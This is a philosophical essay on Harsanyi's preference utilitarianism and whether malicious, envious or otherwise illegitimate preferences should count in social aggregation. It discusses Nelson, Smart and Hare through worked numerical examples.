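# Legitimate and illegitimate preferences in social aggregation

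## Preferences, utilities and Harsanyi's case for adding them up

Preference utilitarianism is the view that a society's good consists in its members getting what they prefer, and that we measure this good by adding up everyone's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi (1920–2000) gave the view its best-known formal defence.

Adding up utilities can favour cruelty. Suppose that two thousand people would enjoy watching one man being humiliated. On a scale common to everyone, he would lose 100 units of utility and each spectator would gain 0.1. The spectators would gain 200 units between them, so humiliating him would raise the total by 100. Most people would say that the crowd's enjoyment should not count here, however large the crowd. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi agreed, and excluded from the total preferences that spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.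 But he had no general test for distinguishing legitimate preferences, whose satisfaction has a claim to count in social decisions, from illegitimate ones. Such a test might be based on preferences alone, or it might need a prior account of the community, including its members' rights, the shares they are entitled to and the institutions they live under.

### From preferences to utilities

A preference, in this literature, is a person's ranking of one possible state of affairs above another. A ranking doesn't show how strong the preference is, so rankings can't be added up. Harsanyi measured strength of preference through choices among risky options, using the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatised in 1944. The following example adapts one about fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025). Ann likes opera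 best, football least, and dinner somewhere in between. We assign opera 1 and football 0. To find the number for dinner, we offer her a choice between dinner for certain and a gamble that yields opera with probability p and football otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, her utility for dinner is 0.6. A utility in this sense is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome, based on choices under risk and not on feelings of pleasure.

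The procedure works if Ann's preferences meet four conditions. She can compare any two prospects. If she likes one prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third. Mixing the same chance of something else into two prospects does not change which of them she prefers. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Her utility for any gamble then equals its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

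Critics complained that such numbers measure only a person's taste for gambling. Harsanyi answered that they also measure how much the person cares about the outcomes, which explains the gambles he takes. A man who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000 is taking poor odds, probably because the $1,000 matters to him at least a thousand times as much as the $5, say because he needs the deposit on a car. Somebody who risks death to escape a despotic government that bars him from university must want an education very badly, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong in giving that want a high social priority. These examples suit his argument, but two people can care equally about something and differ in their willingness to take risks, and the method will then give them different numbers.

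### The aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that anyone who accepts three premises about risky prospects must rank those prospects by a sum of individual utilities.

1. Rational individuals: each person's preferences over prospects satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory.
2. A rational social ranking: the ranking of prospects from society's point of view satisfies them too.
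3. The Pareto condition: society prefers one prospect to another whenever everyone does.

The conclusion is that some set of weights exists for which the social ranking follows

W = a1·u1 + a2·u2 + ... + an·un,

where u1 to un are the utilities of the n individuals, a1 to an are the weights, and W is social utility.

The third premise has several versions of different strengths, and the choice between them affects the weights. In the 1955 version, which Weymark (2013) summarises in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, Harsanyi assumed only that society is indifferent between two options when every individual is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the weights then need not be positive, so society could count somebody's satisfaction as a loss. In his later essay, Harsanyi used a stronger version that makes every weight positive: A ranks above B if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody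 prefers B to A.

Why a sum, and not a product or some rule that looks after the worst off? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Imagine that Ann and Ben can each receive a treat or nothing, and that neither cares what the other gets. Toss a coin in one of two ways. In the first, heads gives a treat to both and tails gives a treat to neither. In the second, heads gives a treat to Ann alone and tails gives one to Ben alone. Ann has an even chance of a treat under both arrangements, and so has Ben. Both are therefore indifferent, and by the Pareto condition society is indifferent as well. Since the social ranking obeys expected utility theory,

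½·W(both) + ½·W(neither) = ½·W(Ann only) + ½·W(Ben only).

If we set W(neither) to zero and multiply by two, the value of both treats equals the value of Ann's plus the value of Ben's. If Ben's outcome is fixed, society must rank gambles over Ann's outcomes exactly as Ann does, so W(Ann only) must be her utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight. The same is true for Ben.

That coin toss illustrates an objection to the theorem's premises. The first arrangement leaves Ann and Ben equal however the coin lands, while the second guarantees that one gets a treat and the other doesn't. Someone who values equality in itself will prefer the first. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that this is a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles, and that one can still accept it for outcomes that are certain. The disagreement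 is over whether a pattern of results can matter when it makes no difference to anyone's own prospects. Harsanyi thought it could not, because he wanted no room in ethics for interests that belong to no individual.

The sketch assumed that neither Ann nor Ben cares what the other receives, but the theorem does not require this. Its utilities are defined over whole states of affairs, so if Ann would hate to see Ben with a treat, her dislike goes into u1 along with her liking for opera. None of the three premises concerns what a preference is about or where it comes from.

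### Equal weights and the impartial observer

The theorem does not fix the weights, which is why Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, described its result as an axiomatisation of "weighted utilitarian" rules. Suppose Ben's tastes are the opposite of Ann's, with football at 1 and opera at 0, except that he too puts the dinner at 0.6. They must spend the evening together.

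| Evening | Ann | Ben | Sum with equal weights | Sum with Ann's weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Football | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dinner | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The dinner wins with equal weights, and with unequal weights as long as neither person's weight is more than one and a half times the other's. If Ann counts double, the opera wins. For any positive weights, the premises imply that the dinner beats a coin toss between opera and football, because the toss is worth only 0.5 to each of them and both prefer the dinner.

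Setting every weight to 1 does not help, because the scale of each person's utilities is a convention. If Ann's scale is stretched from 0–1 to 0–10, her weight must be divided by ten to keep the same social ranking. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until Ann's and Ben's utilities are in a common unit. Finding that unit requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement of how much an outcome matters to one person against how much it matters to another. Harsanyi added a fourth axiom, which requires the social ranking to treat all individuals' utilities symmetrically, but symmetry also makes sense only with a common unit.

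Harsanyi had argued for equal treatment before he proved the theorem. In 1953 he proposed that a moral judgement is the choice a rational person would make with an equal chance of being anyone in society. A millionaire who likes capitalism because he is a millionaire under it is expressing a personal preference. He makes a moral judgement if he would still choose capitalism with an equal chance of landing in any position. He is then comparing two versions of what John Rawls called the basic structure, which consists of a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economic organisation, and the rights, duties and shares they assign. Harsanyi started with people's preferences and used them to rank possible basic structures, whereas Rawls held that principles of justice must first settle which interests count.

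The rest is arithmetic. An impartial observer with a chance of 1/n of being each of n people will, if rational, maximise

(1/n)·(u1 + u2 + ... + un),

the average utility. For Ann and Ben that gives 0.5 for the opera, 0.5 for the football and 0.6 for the dinner. Average and sum rank options in the same way as long as the number of people is fixed.

The observer has to adopt the tastes of the person he imagines being, so he likes football when he imagines being Ben. This fixes how he ranks evenings within Ben's life, but not how being Ben at the football compares with being Ann at the opera. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the observer must himself decide where the top and bottom of each person's scale fall on his own scale. So the device gives everyone an equal chance, but the common unit has to come from outside it.

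Harsanyi thought we compare different people's utilities through imaginative empathy. We picture ourselves in another person's position, with his tastes, education and psychological make-up, and ask how satisfied we would be. He admitted that this depends on an assumption nobody can test directly, which he called the similarity postulate. Under this postulate, people's basic reactions are much alike once we allow for differences of taste, upbringing and so on. He argued that we already rely on it whenever we take other people to be conscious and not robots, and that we can't avoid making these comparisons. If one nut is left at the end of a family trip, for example, somebody has to judge which member of the family needs it most. The second argument is hard to dispute, but the first proves less than he wanted, since we can be certain that Ben has feelings without knowing any rate of exchange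 between his feelings and Ann's.

This kind of impartiality does not protect the man in the square. The observer has one chance in 2,001 of being him and 2,000 chances in 2,001 of being a spectator, with the spectator's taste for humiliation. On the numbers above, the observer expects to gain about 0.05 of a unit, so he favors the humiliation.

Even with a common unit, W may not add up what utilitarians care about. Amartya Sen raised this objection in 1976 and Weymark formalised it in 1991. Utilitarians want the sum of well-being, but the theorem concerns numbers that represent choices under risk, and nothing in the proof connects the two. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of his well-being. Two people at 5 units of well-being each then have utilities that sum to about 4.5, while a pair at 10 and 0 have utilities that sum to about 3.2. W ranks the equal pair higher, although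 total well-being is the same in both cases. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify the resulting view as prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Greaves replies that Sen and Weymark assume a precise measure of well-being that nobody had. Before decision theory, people could say that one life went better than another, but "twice as large a gain in well-being" was as ambiguous as calling one box "twice as big" as another, which might mean twice the side, twice the face or twice the volume. If so, Harsanyi gave an indefinite notion a definite scale rather than replacing one definite notion with another. Greaves holds the claim about language only tentatively, and grants that the theorem alone yields no more than weighted utilitarianism. Her reply seems to answer the charge of changing the subject well enough, but the spectators' utilities are positive whichever side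 is right.

### Preference autonomy and true preferences

Nineteenth-century utilitarians added up pleasure and pain, and G. E. Moore wanted to add up states of mind that have worth in themselves, such as friendship and the appreciation of art. Harsanyi rejected the utilitarians' view because people don't seek only their own pleasure. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased, and his own pleasure is secondary. Harsanyi also rejected Moore's view, since he could find no clear criterion for deciding which states of mind have such worth. He built on preferences because he accepted the principle, which he called preference autonomy, that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

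The principle is most clearly appealing when other people think they know better. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi imagines Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An onlooker may say that Peter has misjudged his talents or job prospects, since those would be mistakes by Peter's own standards, but not that he chose wrongly because mathematics is nobler, unless Peter wants to choose by nobility. Harsanyi argued that holding a competent adult to somebody else's values is a moral imposition and also lacks rational grounds, because he could not imagine what an argument for the superiority of those values would look like. He did not think people must help others satisfy every preference. In his view, they need not give an alcoholic another drink, but they may not forcibly stop him from drinking unless it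 would do utterly intolerable damage to him or serious damage to others.

People sometimes want things that are bad for them, and the principle has to account for this. Harsanyi separated a person's manifest preferences, which show in his behaviour, from his true preferences, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind fit for rational choice. Harsanyi thought social utility should count the true ones. In the 1992 paper he renamed them "informed" preferences and gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it works better than A. Ron's informed preference is for A. A drug addict who decides after careful thought that he wants to quit, and seeks medical help, has an informed preference for quitting even if he gives in to every craving. Harsanyi also accepted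 that an addict who thinks it over just as carefully and decides to carry on has an informed preference for carrying on.

The utilities in the theorem were attractive partly because one could read them from choices. This correction makes that impossible, because no one can watch Ron choose with knowledge he lacks. Harsanyi conceded that informed preferences are theoretical constructs, which an outsider must infer from the person's actual preferences and from what knowledgeable people tend to want, using the outsider's own best information about the facts. An official with bad information will get Ron's true preferences wrong even when acting in good faith.

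Still, the standard remains the person's own, and the correction fixes only his errors. A spectator in the square may not be making any. He may know exactly what the humiliation will do to the man, have thought the matter through, be calm, and even so want to watch.

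## Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism, envy, resentment and malice

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi granted that preferences like this spectator's wish to watch "may very well be" true ones by his definition, but wrote that we must still leave them out of social utility altogether. In a passage of only two paragraphs, he called them "clearly antisocial" and argued from goodwill for excluding them. In a footnote, he credited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with a more general idea that he wished somebody would work out.

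### Malice without error

Correcting people's mistakes does remove some hostility. Suppose X wants his neighbour Y driven out of the village because he thinks Y poisoned his dog. If Y didn't, X has no true preference for driving him out. Correction also removes blind rage. But if X knows that Y never harmed him and wants him to suffer anyway, his malice remains after the correction, as the calm spectator's does.

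Harsanyi needed a separate rule to exclude malicious preferences because he did not argue that a person who fully understood Y's suffering would be unable to enjoy it. That claim is doubtful as psychology, since a skilled tormentor understands his victim very well. It could be made true by definition, by counting nobody as fully rational while he is malicious, but that would hold X to a value he does not share, which preference autonomy forbids.

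A filter, as used here, is any rule that removes, discounts or rewrites preferences before we add them up. Harsanyi's correction for error rewrites preferences, as with Ron's choice of medicine, while his exclusion of antisocial preferences removes them without replacing them. De Vita argues in *Individual preferences and social justice* that even the correction for error allows paternalism, because an official can start from the policy he favours and then attribute to people the "right" preferences to support it. The exclusion at least overrides what somebody wants openly, since it doesn't require anyone to pretend that X really wishes Y well.

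### The argument from goodwill

Harsanyi's argument needs a premise that he left unstated, which is the last of these three:

1. All our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy.
2. No amount of goodwill towards X can oblige me to help X hurt Y out of sheer sadism, ill will or malice.
3. A preference counts in social utility only if goodwill can give us some obligation to help satisfy it.

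It follows that X's malicious preference does not count. For Harsanyi, utilitarian ethics makes all of us members of one moral community, and X remains a member, "but not with his whole personality". The part of him that harbours the hostile feelings is excluded. His other preferences still count despite his cruelty. If he has toothache, his wish for a dentist counts as much as Y's would.

Harsanyi presented the premise about goodwill as part of utilitarian theory, but his theorem doesn't use it, since its premises concern rational choice and unanimous agreement. Kaneko and Nzitat (2007), in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi's Preference Utilitarianism*, show how little goodwill the formal conditions require. In their model, each person forms an ethical ranking from his beliefs about everyone's private preferences. They assume Harsanyi's original Pareto condition, which concerns only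 indifference, and add that the person ethically prefers at least one change that benefits him and leaves everyone else indifferent. His ethical utility then equals the sum of some people's utilities minus the sum of other people's. He can therefore meet every condition while ranking the world higher the worse his enemies fare. The impartial observer doesn't need goodwill either, since he only has to look after his own prospects.

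Goodwill is itself a preference, in the sense that wanting other people to do well ranks states of affairs. But if it is simply added to the total with every other preference, it gives no reason to exclude malice. Its influence would depend on how many people felt it and how strongly, and the crowd in the square may feel very little. Harsanyi must therefore mean the goodwill of whoever is making the moral judgement. His distinction between the millionaire's personal preference and the millionaire's moral judgement leaves room for this. We still need to know why a well-disposed judge should count X's wish to go to the opera but ignore his wish to see Y suffer. X's own preferences don't explain this, since he holds both.

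The premise about helping X sounds undeniable partly because it is ambiguous. On one reading, X's wish gives me some reason to help him, but my goodwill towards Y always gives me a stronger reason to refuse. Ordinary weighing would then be enough, and no preferences would need to be excluded. But this reading is false in the case of the square, where equal goodwill towards everybody gives the spectators 200 units and the man 100. Harsanyi needs the other reading, on which X's wish gives me no reason to help him, however many people share it. Only this reading protects the man however large the crowd is, but it is very close to the conclusion Harsanyi wanted to reach.

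The exclusion can still be defended. Given preference autonomy, Harsanyi can't easily say that X gains nothing when he gets what he wants, but he can say that X's gain gives him no claim on others. De Vita makes a similar separation about pleasure when he observes that we can call something good for a person without settling what kind of claim he has on others. This seems to be Harsanyi's best defence, but it means he needs a theory of claims as well as a theory of preferences. Preference utilitarianism had used a single number for both how well a person does and how much he may ask of others, and this defence separates the two.

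The unstated premise, which links counting a preference to helping somebody satisfy it, leaves some cases open. Suppose an agency must flood either Y's field or Z's to save a town. The losses would be equal, and X would enjoy Y's. Since the agency has to flood one of the fields, it would not be hurting anyone out of malice if it let X's enjoyment break the tie. Harsanyi's exclusion still forbids this. Most people would probably agree with him, but the idea that a person of goodwill would refuse to help a tormentor does not explain why. Similarly, a man who likes watching staged cruelty in films may have a sadistic taste, but satisfying it would not help him hurt anyone. A rule that excludes sadism by name excludes his preference too, and the argument does not support excluding it. J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cited for the contrary view, would have counted malicious pleasures in general.

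Harsanyi's list also contains attitudes of different kinds. Sadism and malice involve wanting somebody to be harmed. Envy sometimes does too. A man who envies his neighbour's garden may want it ruined, or he may just want one like it, and only the first wish involves ill will. Resentment is a response to a supposed wrong, so whether it is antisocial may depend on whether the wrong was real. Harsanyi's passage covers only "clearly" antisocial preferences, so it leaves such cases unsettled.

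Even in clear cases, dividing a personality is harder than the image of membership suggests, because each utility in the theorem is a single number attached to a whole state of affairs. Suppose a man sells drinks in the square, profits from the crowd, and also enjoys the humiliation. His choices among gambles give the event a utility of 0.4. To find out how much of that is malice, we might ask what utility he would give to selling the same number of drinks at a concert. If he says 0.3, we could put the malice at 0.1, provided that he has no feelings about concerts and that his two motives add up. Harsanyi gave no procedure for separating motives in this way.

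### Greed, indifference and the wish for deference

If the two thousand people in the square wanted to divide the man's savings rather than see him humiliated, with the same gains and losses, the total would again rise by 100. They would bear him no ill will and would be just as happy to find the money in a ditch, so Harsanyi's argument would leave all their gains in the sum. A utilitarian can fairly reply that money buys meals and medicine, and that his theory is meant to weigh such gains against a loss. But the man would be as badly off as before, and the exclusion protects him only from people who wish him harm.

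There is even less to exclude when people are indifferent. Commuters who want a faster road past the man's bedroom window may never have thought about him. They have no preference about what happens to him, so each minute they save counts in full.

The wish for deference is harder to classify. Suppose X wants people of lower rank to step off the pavement when he passes. He is fond of them, pays their doctors' bills, and would be hurt if anybody called him malicious. But he wants them to be his inferiors and to show it. The argument from goodwill excludes this preference only if stepping aside hurts them, and those who grew up with the custom may report no hurt. We could instead exclude it because they have as much right to the pavement as he has, but that reason appeals to the standing that members of the community are entitled to, which Harsanyi's passage does not describe.

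De Vita's category of "offensive preferences" is wider than Harsanyi's. A preference is offensive if it is discriminatory, or if satisfying it through public policy would damage other people's lives, dignity or freedom. One of his examples is the attitude that prisoners are better off dead. The category probably also covers the wish for deference, because its definition names the interests that deserve protection. De Vita notes that liberals have traditionally protected these interests through a constitutional charter of rights.

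De Vita then supposes that we accept Harsanyi's exclusion, and adapts a case from the economist Kenneth Arrow. One person is satisfied with water and soybean flour, while another is terribly unhappy without fine food and wine. Neither is hostile to anyone. To make them equally satisfied, a society would have to give the gourmet far more. Harsanyi wanted to maximize total satisfaction rather than equalize it, so he would give the money to whoever would gain the most from it, which could be either person. But he too would let the gourmet's share depend on how much the gourmet minds going without. De Vita argues that we can't tell from the attributes or intensity of preferences whether the demands they make on others are reasonable, and that the standard must come from outside them. He expects Harsanyi to answer with the distinction between manifest and true preferences, but that answer fails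 because a gourmet need not be mistaken about anything.

A filter that only removes preferences also cannot supply missing ones. De Vita describes a boy in north-eastern Brazil who can't go to school because he has to work. He and his parents may well rank a higher income above schooling, since schooling is not a realistic option for them. Their ranking involves no malice, so the filter leaves it in the sum unchanged.

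### Nelson's legitimate interests

In a footnote, Harsanyi credited Nelson with the view that we are obliged to respect only people's legitimate interests, a reference he owed to the game theorist Reinhard Selten. On this view, excluding antisocial preferences is one application of a more general principle of disregarding all illegitimate interests. Harsanyi complained that Nelson gave no "clear formal criterion" for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests. He said that a satisfactory theory would be "a major step forward in utilitarian moral philosophy", but left the problem for another occasion.

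Nelson taught at Göttingen. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nelson, Leonard (1882–1927)*, he founded the Neo-Friesian school, named after the philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries. Few readers could check Harsanyi's complaint. Dieter Birnbacher writes in *Zwischen Kant und Hare* (Krohn, Neißer and Walter 1998) that when Robert Alexy prepared for a 1977 symposium on Nelson, he had to cut open the pages of some of the volumes in Göttingen's university library.

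For Nelson, to have an interest in something is to value it positively or negatively, which does not require a judgement or even the ability to think. An animal in pain therefore has an interest in the pain ending, and Nelson was among the first philosophers to argue on such grounds that animals have rights. The definition is very inclusive, so X, who values Y's suffering, has an interest in that suffering.

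Nelson's rule for resolving conflicts, the law of weighing, forbids acting in a way you could not consent to if the interests of everyone affected were also your own. In a chapter of the collection by Krohn and colleagues, Jörg Schroth sets out the three steps by which Nelson reached it. First, duty never gives us new aims and only limits our pursuit of those we already have. Second, it limits that pursuit only where our aims conflict with other people's interests. Third, where they conflict, we must weigh both sides as if both were ours, so anyone who puts his own interest first needs a better reason than that it is his. Nelson claimed to have found the law by analysing ordinary moral judgements about particular cases. Schroth objects that the steps are already very abstract and that one can't see how Nelson got them from such judgements.

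Nelson proposed that we weigh interests by imagining ourselves in the outer and inner situation of each person affected, or by imagining living through all their situations one after another. This is much like the imaginative empathy Harsanyi used for his interpersonal comparisons, and it has the same problem in the square. A single spectator who takes on the man's interest along with his own faces a loss of 100 against a gain of 0.1, so he can't consent. If the organiser takes on everyone's interests at once, he finds a gain of 200 against a loss of 100, so perhaps he can. On Nelson's view duty only sets limits, so nobody has a duty to put on the spectacle for the crowd. But nobody has a duty to help X get to the opera either, so this feature of the law doesn't separate good wishes from bad ones.

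Harsanyi wanted to know which preferences to exclude before the weighing begins. He therefore could not define an illegitimate interest as one that its owner may not pursue after weighing it against the others. Under that definition, we would have to weigh the malice of all two thousand spectators to find out whether to exclude it.

Nelson also had a theory of "true interest", published by 1914, when Broad reviewed it (*Review of Leonard Nelson, Die Theorie des Wahren Interesses*), some years before the works that Harsanyi cites. If a true interest is what a person wants when he has made no mistakes, calm malice passes the test, as it did with Harsanyi. If it is what a properly educated person would want, malice presumably fails, but then somebody has to decide who is properly educated. Nelson did hold that the correctness of a legal decision depends on the education of the person judging.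 According to Birnbacher, he went as far as rejecting democracy and considering a nation that represented reason entitled to subjugate others. Harsanyi could hardly have accepted a test based on proper education alongside preference autonomy.

His complaint therefore seems fair on the point he cared about, though the footnote makes Nelson's theory sound vaguer than it was. Nelson had an explicit rule for settling conflicts between interests, but no test for separating legitimate interests from illegitimate ones beforehand. The most promising basis for such a test in his work is the right to rational self-determination, which he ascribed to every human being. We could call an interest illegitimate when satisfying it would violate that right. X's wish for deference might well fail this test, but it would be excluded because of a right that Nelson did not derive by adding up what people want.

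### What goes into the theorem

The aggregation theorem is the most rigorous part of Harsanyi's theory, but it doesn't help us decide which preferences to exclude, because it holds for any set of individual rankings that satisfies its conditions. Kaneko and Nzitat apply it to people's private preferences at one stage and to their ethical preferences at the next. We can equally well apply it to preferences with malice, or something else, removed. The table gives the totals for humiliating the man, compared with leaving him alone, under three choices of input.

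| Preferences counted | Spectators | The man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +200 | −100 | +100 |
| All except the spectators' malice | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| All except the man's wish not to be humiliated | +200 | 0 | +200 |

The last row might appeal to a society in which people thought a man of his rank had no right to mind. That row is repugnant, but it satisfies the theorem's premises just as the other two rows do, provided that the Pareto condition for each row refers to the preferences counted in that row.

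That proviso matters for Harsanyi. Suppose Y has emigrated and no longer cares about a plaque that the village once put up in his honour. X wants it smashed out of spite, and nobody else minds either way. Harsanyi's stronger Pareto condition requires society to prefer smashing the plaque, because one person prefers it and no one prefers the opposite. But his exclusion of malice disregards X's wish, which leaves society indifferent. He can't apply both to the same preferences, so the Pareto condition has to apply only to the preferences that remain after the exclusion.

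The condition then loses some of its appeal, which came from the idea that society should not oppose what everybody wants. Suppose two feuding neighbours can either leave each other's gardens alone or wreck them both. Each would lose 1 unit from the ruin of his own garden and gain 2 from the ruin of the other's. Both therefore prefer the wreckage, and they may do so calmly and with full information. Wrecking the gardens is worth 2 units more in total than leaving them alone if the malicious gains count, and 2 units less if they don't. If social utility follows Harsanyi's exclusion, leaving the gardens alone is the better outcome, although neither neighbour prefers it.

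## Whether every preference should count

A utilitarian who counts every preference lets the feuding neighbours wreck both gardens, and he can say that each of them wanted it.

Counting every preference has other advantages. Nobody has to work out how much of the drinks seller's 0.4 is malice. No official decides which wishes are vicious, which matters because officials and majorities get this wrong. Even a society that thought a man of low rank had no right to mind being humiliated would have to count his suffering. People are also treated equally in an obvious sense, since equally strong preferences have equal weight whoever holds them. The disadvantage is that the spectators' enjoyment in the square counts as a gain like any other. J. J. C. Smart and R. M. Hare both accepted this and thought it would make almost no difference in practice.

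### Smart's deluded sadist

To find out whether a cruel pleasure is bad in itself, we need a case in which it does no harm. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, imagined a universe with a single conscious inhabitant, who is delighted by his false belief that there are others in terrible torment. Smart compared this universe with an empty one, and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. Unlike Moore, he preferred the deluded sadist's universe to both, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt. He concluded that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that pleasures are bad only when they harm the person who has them or somebody else.

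Smart admitted that the deluded sadist is repugnant, and tried to explain why. If we had received an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would find it disgusting, although nothing is wrong with it. Similarly, sadists in our universe almost always do harm, so we have learned to recoil from sadism itself. We also use the word "bad" both for what we dislike in itself and for what we dislike because of its effects, so the two are easy to confuse.

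This explains how we could feel repugnance even if cruel pleasures were not bad in themselves. It doesn't show that the repugnance is a mistake, since we would presumably also feel it if such pleasures were bad in themselves. The comparison with cheese also leaves out that people object to the sadist's response to suffering he believes is real, and that response is the same whether or not the victims exist.

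Accepting Smart's ranking settles little about the square, because the deluded sadist needs nothing from anybody, whereas the spectators can have their pleasure only if somebody humiliates the man. A reader can consistently think that a universe with one happy sadist is better than an empty one and deny that anyone should supply him with victims.

The case also fits a theory of pleasure better than a theory of preference. The sadist wants other beings to suffer and none do, so that wish is frustrated, however happy he is. A preference utilitarian can count only his wish to enjoy himself as satisfied. The choice of theory would affect whether the organiser in the square could hire an actor to play the victim without making the crowd worse off. The crowd would lose no pleasure as long as it never found out, but its preference for a real victim would be frustrated.

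Smart did not much mind if people disagreed with him about the deluded sadist. He thought the effects of sadism give us enough reason to abhor it in all actual cases, so people who disagree about ultimate ends will still agree about what to do.

### Hare's two levels

Hare (1919–2002), an Oxford philosopher, based his utilitarianism on the meaning of moral words. His argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981) has three steps. If I say that I ought to do something to you, I must accept that you ought to do the same to me if I were in exactly your position, with your character and desires. If I fully know what you want in that position, I must now want the same thing, equally strongly, for myself if I were in it. Your preference and mine then conflict, and I weigh them against each other as I would two wishes of my own.

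Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, illustrates the weighing with a teacher who would like to cycle to a meeting, with a preference of strength 4. Two students are already waiting and would rather he drove, with strengths of 3 and 2. Since 4 − 3 − 2 is −1, he should take the car. If a third student wants him to cycle because she would enjoy seeing him arrive exhausted, and her preference has a strength of 2, the sum becomes +1 and he should cycle. Hare's second step concerns what each person wants to happen to himself or herself, but this doesn't exclude her preference, because her enjoyment is something that happens to her.

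*Utility and Rights* (Frey 1984) includes a reply by Hare to J. L. Mackie, who wanted to base morality on rights. Hare argued that to be concerned for somebody is to seek his good, so equal concern for everybody means giving equal weight to equal interests. He then described an apparent counterexample. Tom is consumed with desire for Ann, who has a slight preference for refusing him just now. If we weigh only those two preferences, Tom's prevails. Yet Ann has a right to refuse, and the law should protect it.

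Hare explained this by dividing moral thinking into two levels. At the critical level we give every preference its full weight and use the result to choose principles for general use. At the intuitive level we live by those principles, which have to be simple enough to learn. An impartial critical thinker would choose principles that gave Ann her right, because their general acceptance would serve everyone's interests best, even though they favour Ann over Tom in this case. Hare thought we should be extremely reluctant to override such rights, and should feel bad if we did. A rule against cruelty works in the same way, since someone who has absorbed it follows it without first counting how many people in the crowd want the cruelty.

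Hare's hardest case was the fanatic. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he imagined a Nazi who wants all Jews killed and would still want it if he turned out to be a Jew himself. In *Moral Thinking* Hare thought that most fanatics can't or won't think critically, and hold on to their convictions without weighing what their victims want. The other kind of fanatic would weigh it and still favour the killing, which would require a preference stronger than all his victims' preferences combined. If such a person existed, critical thinking would support him, but Hare did not expect to meet one.

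Hare's reply that nobody is likely to hate intensely enough to outweigh the victims' losses is plausible for a single fanatic. If ten victims would each lose 100 units, he would have to care by more than 1,000 units, and we may doubt that anyone's hatred is so strong. But 1,001 people who each care by one unit also outweigh the ten victims, and none of them has to hate intensely. Hare's reply limits only how strongly one person can hate, so it doesn't rule out cases where many people each hate mildly.

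Harsanyi discussed the subject in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), an essay in *Hare and Critics* (Seanor and Fotion 1988), which collects essays on Hare's *Moral Thinking* with his point-by-point responses. Harsanyi and Hare had much in common, but they disagreed about whether to exclude malevolent preferences. Harsanyi based the exclusion on goodwill. Hare's theory contains a reply, because it derives the weighing of preferences from the logic of "ought" instead. On that theory, a critical thinker who left out malevolent preferences would be relying on a moral intuition at the level where he is supposed to be testing intuitions. The exclusion would be appropriate only in everyday life, as one of the rules that critical thinking recommends.

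The reply works only if the derivation does, and Rabinowicz doubts the derivation's second step. If I had a sadistic disposition, I would want to cause pain, but knowing this doesn't make me now want to cause pain in that imaginary case, because I don't endorse a preference I judge corrupt. Rabinowicz suggests qualifying the step or treating it as a requirement of rationality. If we qualify it to leave out corrupt preferences, Hare's theory excludes some preferences after all, and which ones it excludes depends on what the person reasoning considers corrupt, so someone who despised opera could exclude Ann's preference.

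The third step has a gap, which Rabinowicz credits earlier critics with finding. After the teacher has imagined being each student, he has one preference about the actual situation, another about a situation in which he is the first student, and a third about one in which he is the second. These preferences concern different situations, so they don't conflict. He can make them conflict by extending his wish to cycle so that it covers the two imaginary cases, as Hare seems to intend. But then his preference of strength 4 is weighed against the 3 in one case and the 2 in the other, and outweighs each, although the two together should outweigh it. The same procedure would save the man in the square, because his wish not to be humiliated, extended to the cases in which I am a spectator, would be weighed against one spectator's enjoyment at a time and always outweigh it. Hare needs a further premise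 to get the sum, and with it the verdict for the crowd. One proposal is to pretend not to know which person one is, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does, but Hare wanted no pretence in moral reasoning.

### The 101st spectator

Smart and Hare both rely on hostile preferences being outweighed in practice. Suppose the man in the square loses 100 units and each spectator gains 1. With 100 spectators the total is zero, and with 101 it is +1. The last spectator enjoys it no more than the others, and the man loses no more than before, but humiliating him is now the better choice.

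A utilitarian will object that the calculation omits what else the spectators could be doing and how the entertainment affects other people. If a concert would give each spectator 0.9 units, the humiliation gives each only 0.1 more, so it needs 1,001 spectators to be the better option. Cruel entertainment may also make people crueller or more afraid. If this does a fixed 900 units of harm, the humiliation again needs 1,001 spectators. If the harm grows with the audience, at half a unit per spectator, it needs 201. The humiliation is unjustified at every audience size only if each spectator causes at least as much harm as he gains. That might be true in a village where everyone knows the victim, but it is hard to believe of a million people watching alone at home.

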